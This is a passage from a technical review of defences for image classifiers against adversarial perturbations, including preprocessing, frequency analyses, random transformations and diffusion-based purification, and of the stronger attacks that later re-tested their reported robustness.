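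AID-purifier helped one adversarially trained classifier on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Against perturbations of up to 12/255, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But the classifier was unusually weak to begin with, and standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% in the same setting.

The researchers still consider test-time defences promising, partly because the extra computation might cost an attacker more than the defender.

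### A cheaper reply

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, respond to these failures by dropping per-image optimization. Their method, RFI, edits the classifier's last layer once, after training. Like a preprocessor, it is meant for someone who wants to make a finished classifier more robust, but it does not alter the image.

Let φ(x) be the features that the last layer receives and β_c the weights it uses to score class c. RFI averages φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training images and finds the eigenvectors uᵢ of the resulting matrix, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, and its score for class c is

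s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ (β_cᵀ uᵢ)²

A direction scores high when the features vary a lot along it and the class depends on it. RFI keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class, collects them in a matrix Ũ, and replaces the weights β with ŨŨᵀβ, which doesn't slow classification. The low-scoring directions it discards are supposed to be easier for an attacker to exploit.

Singh and colleagues report that RFI raises the accuracy of a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, or to 61.02% with a better choice of K. In the same test, SODEF lowered accuracy to 57.23% and Anti-adversary lowered it to 58.70%. The gain from RFI is probably smaller than it looks. Under FAB, another attack they ran, the two versions of RFI reached only 60.21% and 60.38% accuracy. An image is robust only if every attack on it fails, so the gain is less than one point.

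Their results on smaller networks are mixed. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 42.20% accuracy when attacked directly, but only 34.80% on adversarial images computed on its RFI version. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that RFI makes the network stronger. It also means that the direct attack was far from the best available, so small differences in that network's accuracy before and after RFI are hard to trust. The TRADES network doesn't have this problem, because its accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks (51.98% and 51.70%). With RFI, its accuracy was about 53.5%, a gain of about 1.5 points.

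### Why a filter has less to remove

These results don't explain why even a harmless filter adds so little to adversarial training. One explanation concerns spatial frequency. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies (broad, gradual changes in brightness). Blurring and JPEG compression mainly remove high frequencies (fine detail), so they work best against high-frequency attacks.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the frequency content of the perturbations that succeeded. The perturbations against a naturally trained classifier were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so a filter could remove a good part of the attack and lose little of the picture. Those against an adversarially trained classifier were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the photographs,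 so a filter that removed them would remove the picture too.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, removed everything above a cutoff frequency, and gradually raised the cutoff. With naturally trained convolutional networks, accuracy climbed to about 40% and then fell to 0% as the high frequencies returned. With adversarially trained networks, accuracy levelled off at the classifier's usual robust accuracy, without the steep fall. So no cutoff gave these networks a comparable benefit, even though the attack didn't account for the filter.

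They also swapped frequencies between clean and attacked versions of the same image. The attack worked mainly through its middle and high frequencies on the naturally trained network, and mainly through its low and middle frequencies on the adversarially trained one.

A filter is still not a good defence for a naturally trained classifier. Yin and colleagues added noise at one frequency at a time and found that such a classifier was sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies. An attacker who knows about the filter can search among the frequencies it lets through.

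In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) put the preprocessors from the four best defences in the 2017 contest, one at a time, in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network, the InceptionResNet-V2 that Chen and colleagues combined with pixel discretization. The preprocessors were HGD, the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, a mix of shifts and rotations, and median smoothing. The attacker computed perturbations on the network without the preprocessor, at 16/255, using only the lowest 18% of frequency components.

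The preprocessors gave almost no protection against the low-frequency attack, which succeeded as often against HGD as it did with no preprocessor. Perturbations confined to the same number of high, middle or random frequencies were less effective, so the attack's success came from using low frequencies rather than from the smaller search space. The attacker did not need to know which preprocessor was in use. However, people can see low-frequency perturbations at this budget.

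### Where the frequency studies disagree

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the shift in vulnerability from high to low frequencies after adversarial training is specific to CIFAR-10. They restricted each attack to one of 64 frequencies. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the naturally trained classifier and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one, consistent with the other studies. On ImageNet and a reduced version of it, attacks on naturally trained classifiers already relied on low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training made those classifiers more robust across the whole frequency range but did not change the overall pattern. These trends held when they changed the architecture, image size or norm, so Maiya and colleagues attribute them to the dataset.

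They also object to using filters as evidence of which frequencies an attack uses. If accuracy recovers when high frequencies are blocked, the attack seems to have been in those frequencies. But the same test doesn't work for low frequencies, because blocking them removes most of the information about the label. The frequency-swapping experiment partly addresses this objection because it keeps the whole picture and swaps only part of the attack, but it covers only CIFAR-10.

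Sharma and colleagues seem to disagree with other studies about CIFAR-10. When they confined the attack on Mądry and colleagues' classifier to low frequencies, its success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 components to 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. They concluded that low-frequency attacks are a problem only for large images. But any restriction should weaken an attack that already has enough steps to search the full space. The attack still succeeded 46.4% of the time with the lowest 16 × 16 components, a quarter of the total, which fits well with its strength being mostly in the low frequencies.

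The conflict over ImageNet is harder to resolve. Sharma and colleagues found adversarially trained networks about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as an undefended one, whereas Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training helps at every frequency. The first study trained only on single-step attacks and tested with an attack budget of 16/255. The second used a different training method and a budget of 4/255. Either difference could explain the conflict. Because single-step training is weak, the earlier result is a poor guide to current classifiers.

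The dataset is probably not the only factor. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its architecture and training method. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the damage from attacks on naturally trained vision transformers comes from low and middle frequencies, even on CIFAR-10. A low-pass filter should therefore remove little of an attack on a transformer. Yet in Belousov and colleagues' test, a simple blur kept DINOv2, a transformer, at 88.6% accuracy under an oblivious PGD attack. That test used larger photographs and a smaller perturbation budget, which may explain the difference. A blur can also disrupt a finely tuned perturbation without removing most of it.

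## Does training the classifier on preprocessed images help?

Retraining a classifier on preprocessed images restores much of the clean accuracy lost to preprocessing. The developer can do this with or without adversarial examples generated during training, and this choice greatly affects robustness.

Natural retraining passes unattacked images through the preprocessor. If the preprocessor makes a random choice r, the objective is

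min over θ of E[ L(θ, Tᵣ(x), y) ]

where the average covers both the images and the random choices. Adversarial training through the preprocessor adds an attacker who knows T but can't predict r:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E over r [ L(θ, Tᵣ(x + δ), y) ] ]

Adversarial training that includes the preprocessing step T is much closer to what a defender wants, but for every batch of training images, the developer has to find the perturbations that maximize the classifier's loss after T is applied. If the attack used to find them is weak, the classifier learns to resist only weak attacks. Several published combinations of preprocessing and adversarial training failed for this reason.

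### Natural retraining with a random preprocessor

Gao and colleagues argue that natural retraining undoes the protection a random preprocessor gives. They call a classifier invariant to the preprocessor if F(Tᵣ(x)) = F(x) for every image and every random choice. An attacker facing an invariant classifier can ignore the preprocessor and attack F directly. Retraining recovers the classifier's clean accuracy by pushing it towards invariance.

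They illustrate this with "images" that consist of a single number x. The two classes, labelled −1 and +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed around its label with variance 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε.

The preprocessor adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². This moves the centres of the two classes to 0 and 2, but the classifier's boundary stays at 0. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. The system can then classify many noisy copies of x and take a majority vote. With enough copies, the noise cancels out and the system again classifies x by its sign.

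Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and let Φ′(x) = Φ(x / √(1 + σ²)). The robustness of each system is then

undefended, or with majority vote: Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

defended: [Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε)] / [Φ′(0) + Φ′(2)]

retrained: Φ′(1 − ε) / Φ′(1)

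The table gives the values of these formulas at ε = 0.5 and σ² = 1. In the last column, the denominator is instead the total number of points, as in the usual definition of robust accuracy.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust, among correctly classified points | Robust, among all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defended | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
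| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Among correctly classified points, the preprocessor helps, but retraining and voting remove this benefit. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness, as they measure it, strictly decreases as invariance increases.

The order is reversed when all points are counted. The preprocessor lowers robust accuracy by 8 percentage points, and retraining and voting restore it. The defended system misclassifies half of the −1 class before any attack, and measuring robustness only on correctly classified points leaves these errors out. Most of the remaining points belong to the +1 class, which the preprocessor has pushed away from the boundary. By either measure, the preprocessor adds no robustness once the system has recovered its clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to the errors that the preprocessor introduces.

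They then tested real images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy. The preprocessor applied up to six random transformations, and the system took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Without retraining, the transformations reduced both clean accuracy and the attack's success rate. Retraining on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but an adaptive attack at 8/255 then succeeded on nearly every image. The success rate excludes images the system already misclassified, but there were so few of these that robust accuracy must be close to zero whether or not they are counted.

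Gaussian noise gave a similar result. When its standard deviation was 0.3 or more, an attacker trying to force a particular wrong label almost never succeeded before retraining, but succeeded far more often afterwards. This measure makes the system look more robust than it was before retraining, because it counts only wrong labels that match the attacker's choice, and heavy noise may cause the classifier to give other wrong labels all the time.

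However, this argument is incomplete. Perfect invariance makes the whole system exactly as robust as the classifier inside it, but retraining also changes that classifier and may make it more robust. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of rounding to two levels per channel, natural retraining raised the share of correctly classified images that survived a small attack from 47% to 58%. Because this share excludes images that were misclassified before the attack, the gain is not just due to better accuracy on unattacked images. The theorem covers random preprocessors, whose noise a majority vote can average out, but rounding always discards the same detail, which voting cannot recover.

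### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each colour value x with a string of l digits. The k-th digit is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. An ordinary network cannot process these strings, so it has to be trained on them.

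The encoding has no useful gradient, so the developers designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which works on the encoded values. They used it to test the defence and, with seven steps per image, to train it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, they reported 50% robust accuracy from the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

Their own tests already showed a sign of obfuscated gradients, because a black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. The black-box attack used adversarial images computed on a different, adversarially trained network without the encoding, and it lowered accuracy to 67%.

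Athalye and colleagues attacked the system with BPDA, using the stand-in

g(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

which rises gradually above each threshold, whereas the real digit jumps from 0 to 1. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0%. With it, the network still scored 80% against LS-PGA but only 30% against BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the classifier considerably less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

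Adversarial training through a preprocessor need not do this much damage, as the small gains from Chen and colleagues' best codebooks on CIFAR-10 show.

### ME-Net

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a preprocessor that they believed would add to adversarial training. It deletes random pixels to try to break up the attacker's pattern, then rebuilds the image from the remaining pixels.

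The rebuilding step treats the image as a matrix and looks for a simple matrix that fits the surviving pixels. "Simple" here means low rank, so that a few patterns account for most of the rows and columns. One version minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

min ‖M̂‖* such that M̂ᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ at every pixel kept

A faster version, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), discards the small singular values. This approach suits natural images. For the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five singular values capture 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values).

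For natural retraining, Yang and colleagues made ten differently masked and rebuilt copies of each training image. For adversarial training, they used seven PGD steps, with BPDA to pass gradients through the rebuilding step. They tested the models with 1,000 steps of BPDA, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked some of the same models with the same perturbation limit. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier.

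| Training | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net (nuclear norm), natural | 40.8% | 13% |
| ME-Net (USVT), natural | not reported | 15% |
| ME-Net (nuclear norm), adversarial | 52.8% | not tested |
| ME-Net (USVT), adversarial | 51.9% | 32% |
| Adversarial training alone | 45.0% | over 40% |

In the original tests, ME-Net raised robust accuracy by about 8 points over adversarial training, and it raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.5%. The gain in robust accuracy was 23 points on SVHN, whose images of house numbers have especially low rank, while on MNIST the two methods were about equal. Yang and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network that used thermometer encoding, again for 1,000 steps. Its accuracy under attack was only 12.3%, even lower than Athalye and colleagues had found.

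The original attack on ME-Net computed each gradient from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues used EOT to average the gradient over 40 masks at each step. Before adding EOT, they reproduced the original attack and found accuracies of 35% and 50% for the two USVT models, so the stronger attack explains the drop. Yang and colleagues had tried two attacks designed for ME-Net, but both were weaker than plain BPDA, so they provided no further evidence of robustness.

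In the re-test, the adversarially trained USVT model scored lower than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was probably too weak, as with thermometer encoding. They did not test adversarial training with the nuclear norm version, which would have taken about ten years of processor time. The 52.8% figure therefore has not been directly refuted, but the naturally trained nuclear norm model did no better than the USVT one under the stronger attack.

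Tramèr and colleagues also removed the preprocessor and attacked the naturally trained classifier by itself. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although its developers had never trained it on attacked images. So natural retraining had given the classifier some robustness of its own, which may account for much of the 15% accuracy that the full system kept.

### A barrage of random transformations

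After EOT defeated several random preprocessors, some researchers tried far more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms* (BaRT), from 2019, chooses several transformations from a large collection and applies them in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes among BaRT's ten groups of transformations. The developer applies the transformations during both training and testing, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, so BaRT includes natural retraining.

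BaRT's developers tested it with both BPDA and EOT and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the system in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* and found that the attack had been weak. BPDA needs a stand-in for every transformation, and BaRT's developers had trained small neural networks as the stand-ins, even for transformations whose exact gradients were available.

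The table gives accuracy on Imagenette (the same dataset that Gao and colleagues used) after 40 attack steps at 16/255.

| Gradients used by the attacker | Nearly full BaRT, 26 transformations | Differentiable only, 21 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly learned stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

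The learned stand-ins worked less well than pretending that the transformations did nothing, partly because the networks could move information only a distance of about 11 pixels. That is too little to imitate cropping and enlarging an image 224 pixels wide. The networks had also learned from unaltered images, but during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already changed. Because gradients pass through several transformations in a row, one bad stand-in can spoil the result.

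Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used only differentiable transformations and automatically tuned the strength and probability of each. They also designed a better attack. It averages the classifier's raw scores over the random draws, rather than the losses as standard EOT does, then increases the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines several kinds of momentum to smooth its direction from step to step. These changes make the gradients less noisy or help the attack work despite the noise.

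On Imagenette, the tuned defence kept 70.79% accuracy under standard EOT but only 6.34% under the new attack. AutoAttack combined with EOT barely worked, leaving accuracy at 85.46%. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, but when the defence is random, a single mistake may be due to chance. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that this kind of defence is robust.

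Finally, Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained the system with their new attack. The table compares the results at 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
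| Random transformations, natural retraining | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations, adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

Natural retraining provides some robustness on CIFAR-10, but it reduces clean accuracy as much as adversarial training does, and its robust accuracy is 15 points lower. Adding adversarial training narrows that difference to 4 points. The paper's abstract calls this "a large robustness gain", which is true of CIFAR-10 but not of Imagenette, where the gain is about 2 points. On both datasets, adversarial training does better without the transformations.

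The difficulty is again the training attack. Ten PGD steps come close to the best known attack on an ordinary network, but even the new attack needs more than 1,000 steps against the random transformations before accuracy levels off. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough compute for only 50 steps per training image. They think 1,000-step training might produce a robust system on Imagenette, but it required too much compute to try. Their results show that this combination is impractical with the attacks they had, but don't rule out that a faster attack could make it work.

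### Many resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined a random preprocessor with changes to the classifier itself. The preprocessor makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise to them, shifts them by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour, then enlarges them to the same size and stacks them. The stack has 12 colour channels instead of the usual three, so the classifier needs a new first layer and has to be retrained.

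They also found that an attack on a network's final answer leaves most of its earlier layers unaffected. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still contain mostly dog-like features. Their system therefore trains a small classifier on each layer and combines the answers. Averaging would let one badly fooled layer dominate, so their method, CrossMax, adjusts the scores to keep any layer or class from having an unfair advantage, then uses the third-highest score for each class. The strongest version combines three such networks.

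"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 without adversarial training, and 78.13% after a few rounds of training on single-step attacks. The best RobustBench entry at the time had 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 48.16% and 51.28%, compared with 42.67% for the best entry.

The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so adversarial training improved the result by just eight images, from 92 correct to 100. The reported scores also appear to come from running the attacked images through the random system again, which gives it another chance to answer correctly. After both attacks in the AutoAttack test, the adversarially trained system scored 72.65% on CIFAR-10 and 43.04% on CIFAR-100. By these scores, it does not beat the best CIFAR-10 entry and barely beats the best CIFAR-100 entry.

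A stronger attack removed most of the robustness of the version without adversarial training. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reduced that version's accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on 100 CIFAR-10 images and from 47.9% to 13.6% on 100 CIFAR-100 images.

These figures come from a corrected version of their paper. The first version reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 16 grey levels after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160. The attackers acknowledged the mistake.

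Fort attacked a stronger version of the system than Zhang and colleagues had tested, kept the attack within the budget, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible, and both are far below the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the system. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the system labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Most people agreed with the system when they chose from a short list of labels. If changes of 8 grey levels can alter what people see in such small images, the usual test slightly understates robustness, but two images and a short list of labels are too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

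Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained version because its developers had not released it, so their attack does not show whether the 78% figure is right. There is good reason to doubt it, because the same preprocessor and combination method had proved much less robust than reported when used without adversarial training. The training also used only single-step attacks, which are often too weak to prepare a network for multi-step ones.

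## Can a purifier replace adversarial training?

Rounding and blurring only remove information. A generative purifier also generates detail to replace some of what it removes, so it can destroy much more of the attack and still leave the classifier a recognizable image. Its developer can train it once on ordinary images and place it in front of any classifier. If purification worked well enough, developers would not need adversarial training, which takes extra computation and lowers accuracy on clean images.

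DiffPure made this look possible. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built it around a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. It works like this:

1. Add Gaussian noise ε to the incoming image x, up to a chosen level t: x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε. The factor α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows.
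2. Run the denoising process back from t to 0. At each step the network estimates which small change would make the image more probable, applies it, and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result with a naturally trained classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, more than five times an attack budget of 8/255.

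### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. With enough noise, the denoiser has almost no trace of the attack to work from. But it also has little trace of the object in the picture. A second theorem bounds how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

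‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the attack, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with the noise level. The last two terms are the price of adding noise. The bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, so it doesn't show that purification brings the image any closer to the clean one.

The noise level is therefore a compromise, because too much noise removes the meaning of the image and too little leaves the perturbation in place (Lee and Kim, 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*). In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) gradually increased the noise in DiffPure and found that clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy kept rising.

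Purification does not always need many denoising steps. Li and colleagues measured 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy with 100 steps, and 68.75% and 31.25% with five. But with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising, a single step gave 91.80% and 41.41%.

### DiffPure under successive attacks

DiffPure is hard to attack for practical reasons. The gradient has to pass back through a large network up to 100 times, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) names memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons earlier attacks failed.

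The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as attackers dealt with these obstacles. The two classifiers are a smaller and a larger WideResNet, a common architecture. Accounts of DiffPure's decline often mix results from the two.

| Attack | How it obtains the gradient | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as the identity | 81.45% | 81.40% |
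| AutoAttack, original test | Solves a second equation backwards | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| PGD with EOT, Lee and Kim | Uses a shorter denoising process | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| PGD with EOT, Li and colleagues | Computes it exactly | not reported | 45.83% |
| Attacker knows the random draws | Needs no averaging over draws | 16.8% | not reported |

BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because its simplest stand-in for the purifier assumes that the output resembles the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images.

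Nie and colleagues did better with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving another equation instead of storing every step. This needs little memory, but numerical errors make the gradient inexact. Lee and Kim replaced the denoising process with one that takes fewer, longer steps and attacked it using PGD with EOT. Li and colleagues kept the full process and used gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had probably levelled off.

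DiffPure thus lost about 25 points while the defence and the attack budget stayed the same.

### Is it fair to know the random draws?

The last row of the table is for a different attacker, who knows in advance the random noise that DiffPure draws for each image. For this attacker, the purifier is an ordinary fixed function.

When a server draws fresh noise after receiving an image, the attacker can't know that noise in advance. The usual white-box rules don't give the attacker this knowledge either, so the relevant estimate for DiffPure is about 46%. The 16.8% estimate would apply if the system reused a fixed random seed that the attacker had learned.

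Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need to predict the noise. Suppose an attacked image fools the system on one submission in five. If the attacker submits it ten times, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 20% in a test that submits it only once.

Knowing the draws also helps show where the robustness comes from. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, split a purifier's measured robustness into the part that remains when the draws are fixed and the part that comes from randomness making the attack harder. EOT doesn't remove the second part. In their measurements, the purifier's own noise affected its output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did, so an attack averaged over such different outputs may fit none of them well.

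They also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, although the natural explanation of how it works is that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and the largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316.

The purifier compresses the differences between nearby images. When Liu and Wei used the same random draws to purify a cloud of images around one original, the cloud's average L2 radius shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that compressed more kept more robustness when the draws were fixed. But the compression mostly affects changes that lead away from natural-looking images, so an attack that moves from one natural-looking image towards another largely survives.

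### Newer purifiers

Several later methods have tried to recover the lost ground. The table gives their reported results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.49% | 45.83% | PGD with EOT |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | PGD with EOT |
| ADDT | 89.94% | 55.76% | PGD with EOT |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | PGD with EOT |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | PGD with EOT |
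| PurSAMERE | 85.68% | 69.08% | BPDA |

ADBM, from Li and colleagues, corrects a mismatch in DiffPure. DiffPure's diffusion model learned to denoise clean images with noise added, but during an attack it receives attacked images with noise added. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on attacked images. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε. ADBM learns to predict

ε + c(t) · δ, where c(t) = α(T) √(1 − α(t)) / ((1 − α(T)) √α(t))

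Here T is the noise level at which denoising starts. The coefficient c(t) shrinks to zero as t does, so the network removes the attack δ gradually, along with the noise. In the paper's main comparison, DiffPure had 92.5% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, and ADBM's robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher.

ADDT, from 2025, also fine-tunes the diffusion model. Against an attacker who knows the random draws, it raised accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16% with the DDIM sampler, but only from 16.8% to 17.09% with the original random sampler.

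*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure and then stops the image from drifting into another class. Early in denoising, it keeps pulling the image towards a target a short random distance from the image the system received. The target can't be the received image itself, because that would restore the attack. The pull also has to stop before denoising ends, because robust accuracy was close to zero when it continued throughout.

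The NADD paper suggests that extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. This seems much like the difficulty caused by randomness, the second part of Liu and Wei's split. A test with known random draws would show how much of NADD's 59.52% depends on that difficulty.

AMRM-Pure uses a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, found that even small attacks make these reconstructions much worse, because the network relies on the wrong patches. Their purifier repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce the reconstruction error L_rec:

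x ← Clip( x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x)) )

The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that differentiates this update exactly gets the same gradient as BPDA with the identity. That gradient does not reflect how the purifier will respond to a change in the image. The 62.13% may be too high as a result, although the attack is only slightly weaker if the purifier changes the image only slightly.

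PurSAMERE avoids randomness altogether. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, search near the incoming image for one that a denoiser D would leave almost unchanged. They minimize

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E over ξ of ‖x − D(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is Gaussian noise. The search favours places where R stays low even if the image shifts a little. Hoang and colleagues fix the noise samples in advance and let the attacker know them, so nothing depends on hidden draws. They also train the classifier on purified images as well as ordinary ones.

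The search radius controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Increasing the L2 radius from 2 to 3 raises robust accuracy from 48.17% to 69.08% but lowers clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%.

PurSAMERE has the highest robust accuracy in the table but the weakest evidence for it. Its white-box tests all use BPDA with the identity, under which DiffPure also scored over 80%. Hoang and colleagues compare their result with the 42.2% and 47.7% that Li and colleagues reported for DiffPure and ADBM, but those figures come from attacks that use exact gradients. Increasing the attack from 20 to 200 steps lowered PurSAMERE's accuracy only to 67.9%, but this is weak evidence of robustness if every step uses a poor gradient. PurSAMERE also runs an optimization on every image, as did several of the test-time defences that failed when Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested them.

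The ranking of the other methods isn't settled either, because NADD's robust accuracy was measured on 512 images and has a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Why realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

Attacking a diffusion model takes so much compute that it is difficult to tell whether the model is robust or just inconvenient to attack. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied learned image compression, a kind of purifier that takes less compute. These networks compress an image and then rebuild it. Some are trained only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. Others are also trained for realism, so that the rebuilt images are statistically hard to distinguish from natural photographs. If compression removes the exact texture of leaves on a tree, a realistic model fills in plausible leaves, while an ordinary one may leave a blur.

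The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a naturally trained ResNet-50 under the most effective adaptive attack for each type of compression. Hyperprior is an ordinary model, and HiFiC is its realistic counterpart. CRDR and MRIC have an adjustable level of realism.

| Compression | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
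| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| ELIC | 16.43% | n/a | 4.98% | n/a |
| JPEG | 5.19% | n/a | 0.24% | n/a |

Realism helps in every pair. Räber and colleagues give two reasons: realistic images look like the classifier's training images, whereas images with compression artefacts do not, and the invented detail may cover up what remains of the attack.

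These compression models are deterministic, so randomness can't explain the result. The researchers also tried to rule out obfuscated gradients by training a separate network to imitate each compression model and using its gradients in BPDA. In addition, they attacked realistic models through less realistic versions of the same models. But most of their attacks took only 10 steps, and they used only PGD against MRIC. Given DiffPure's history, a longer attack would be worth running before anyone relies on the 39% figure.

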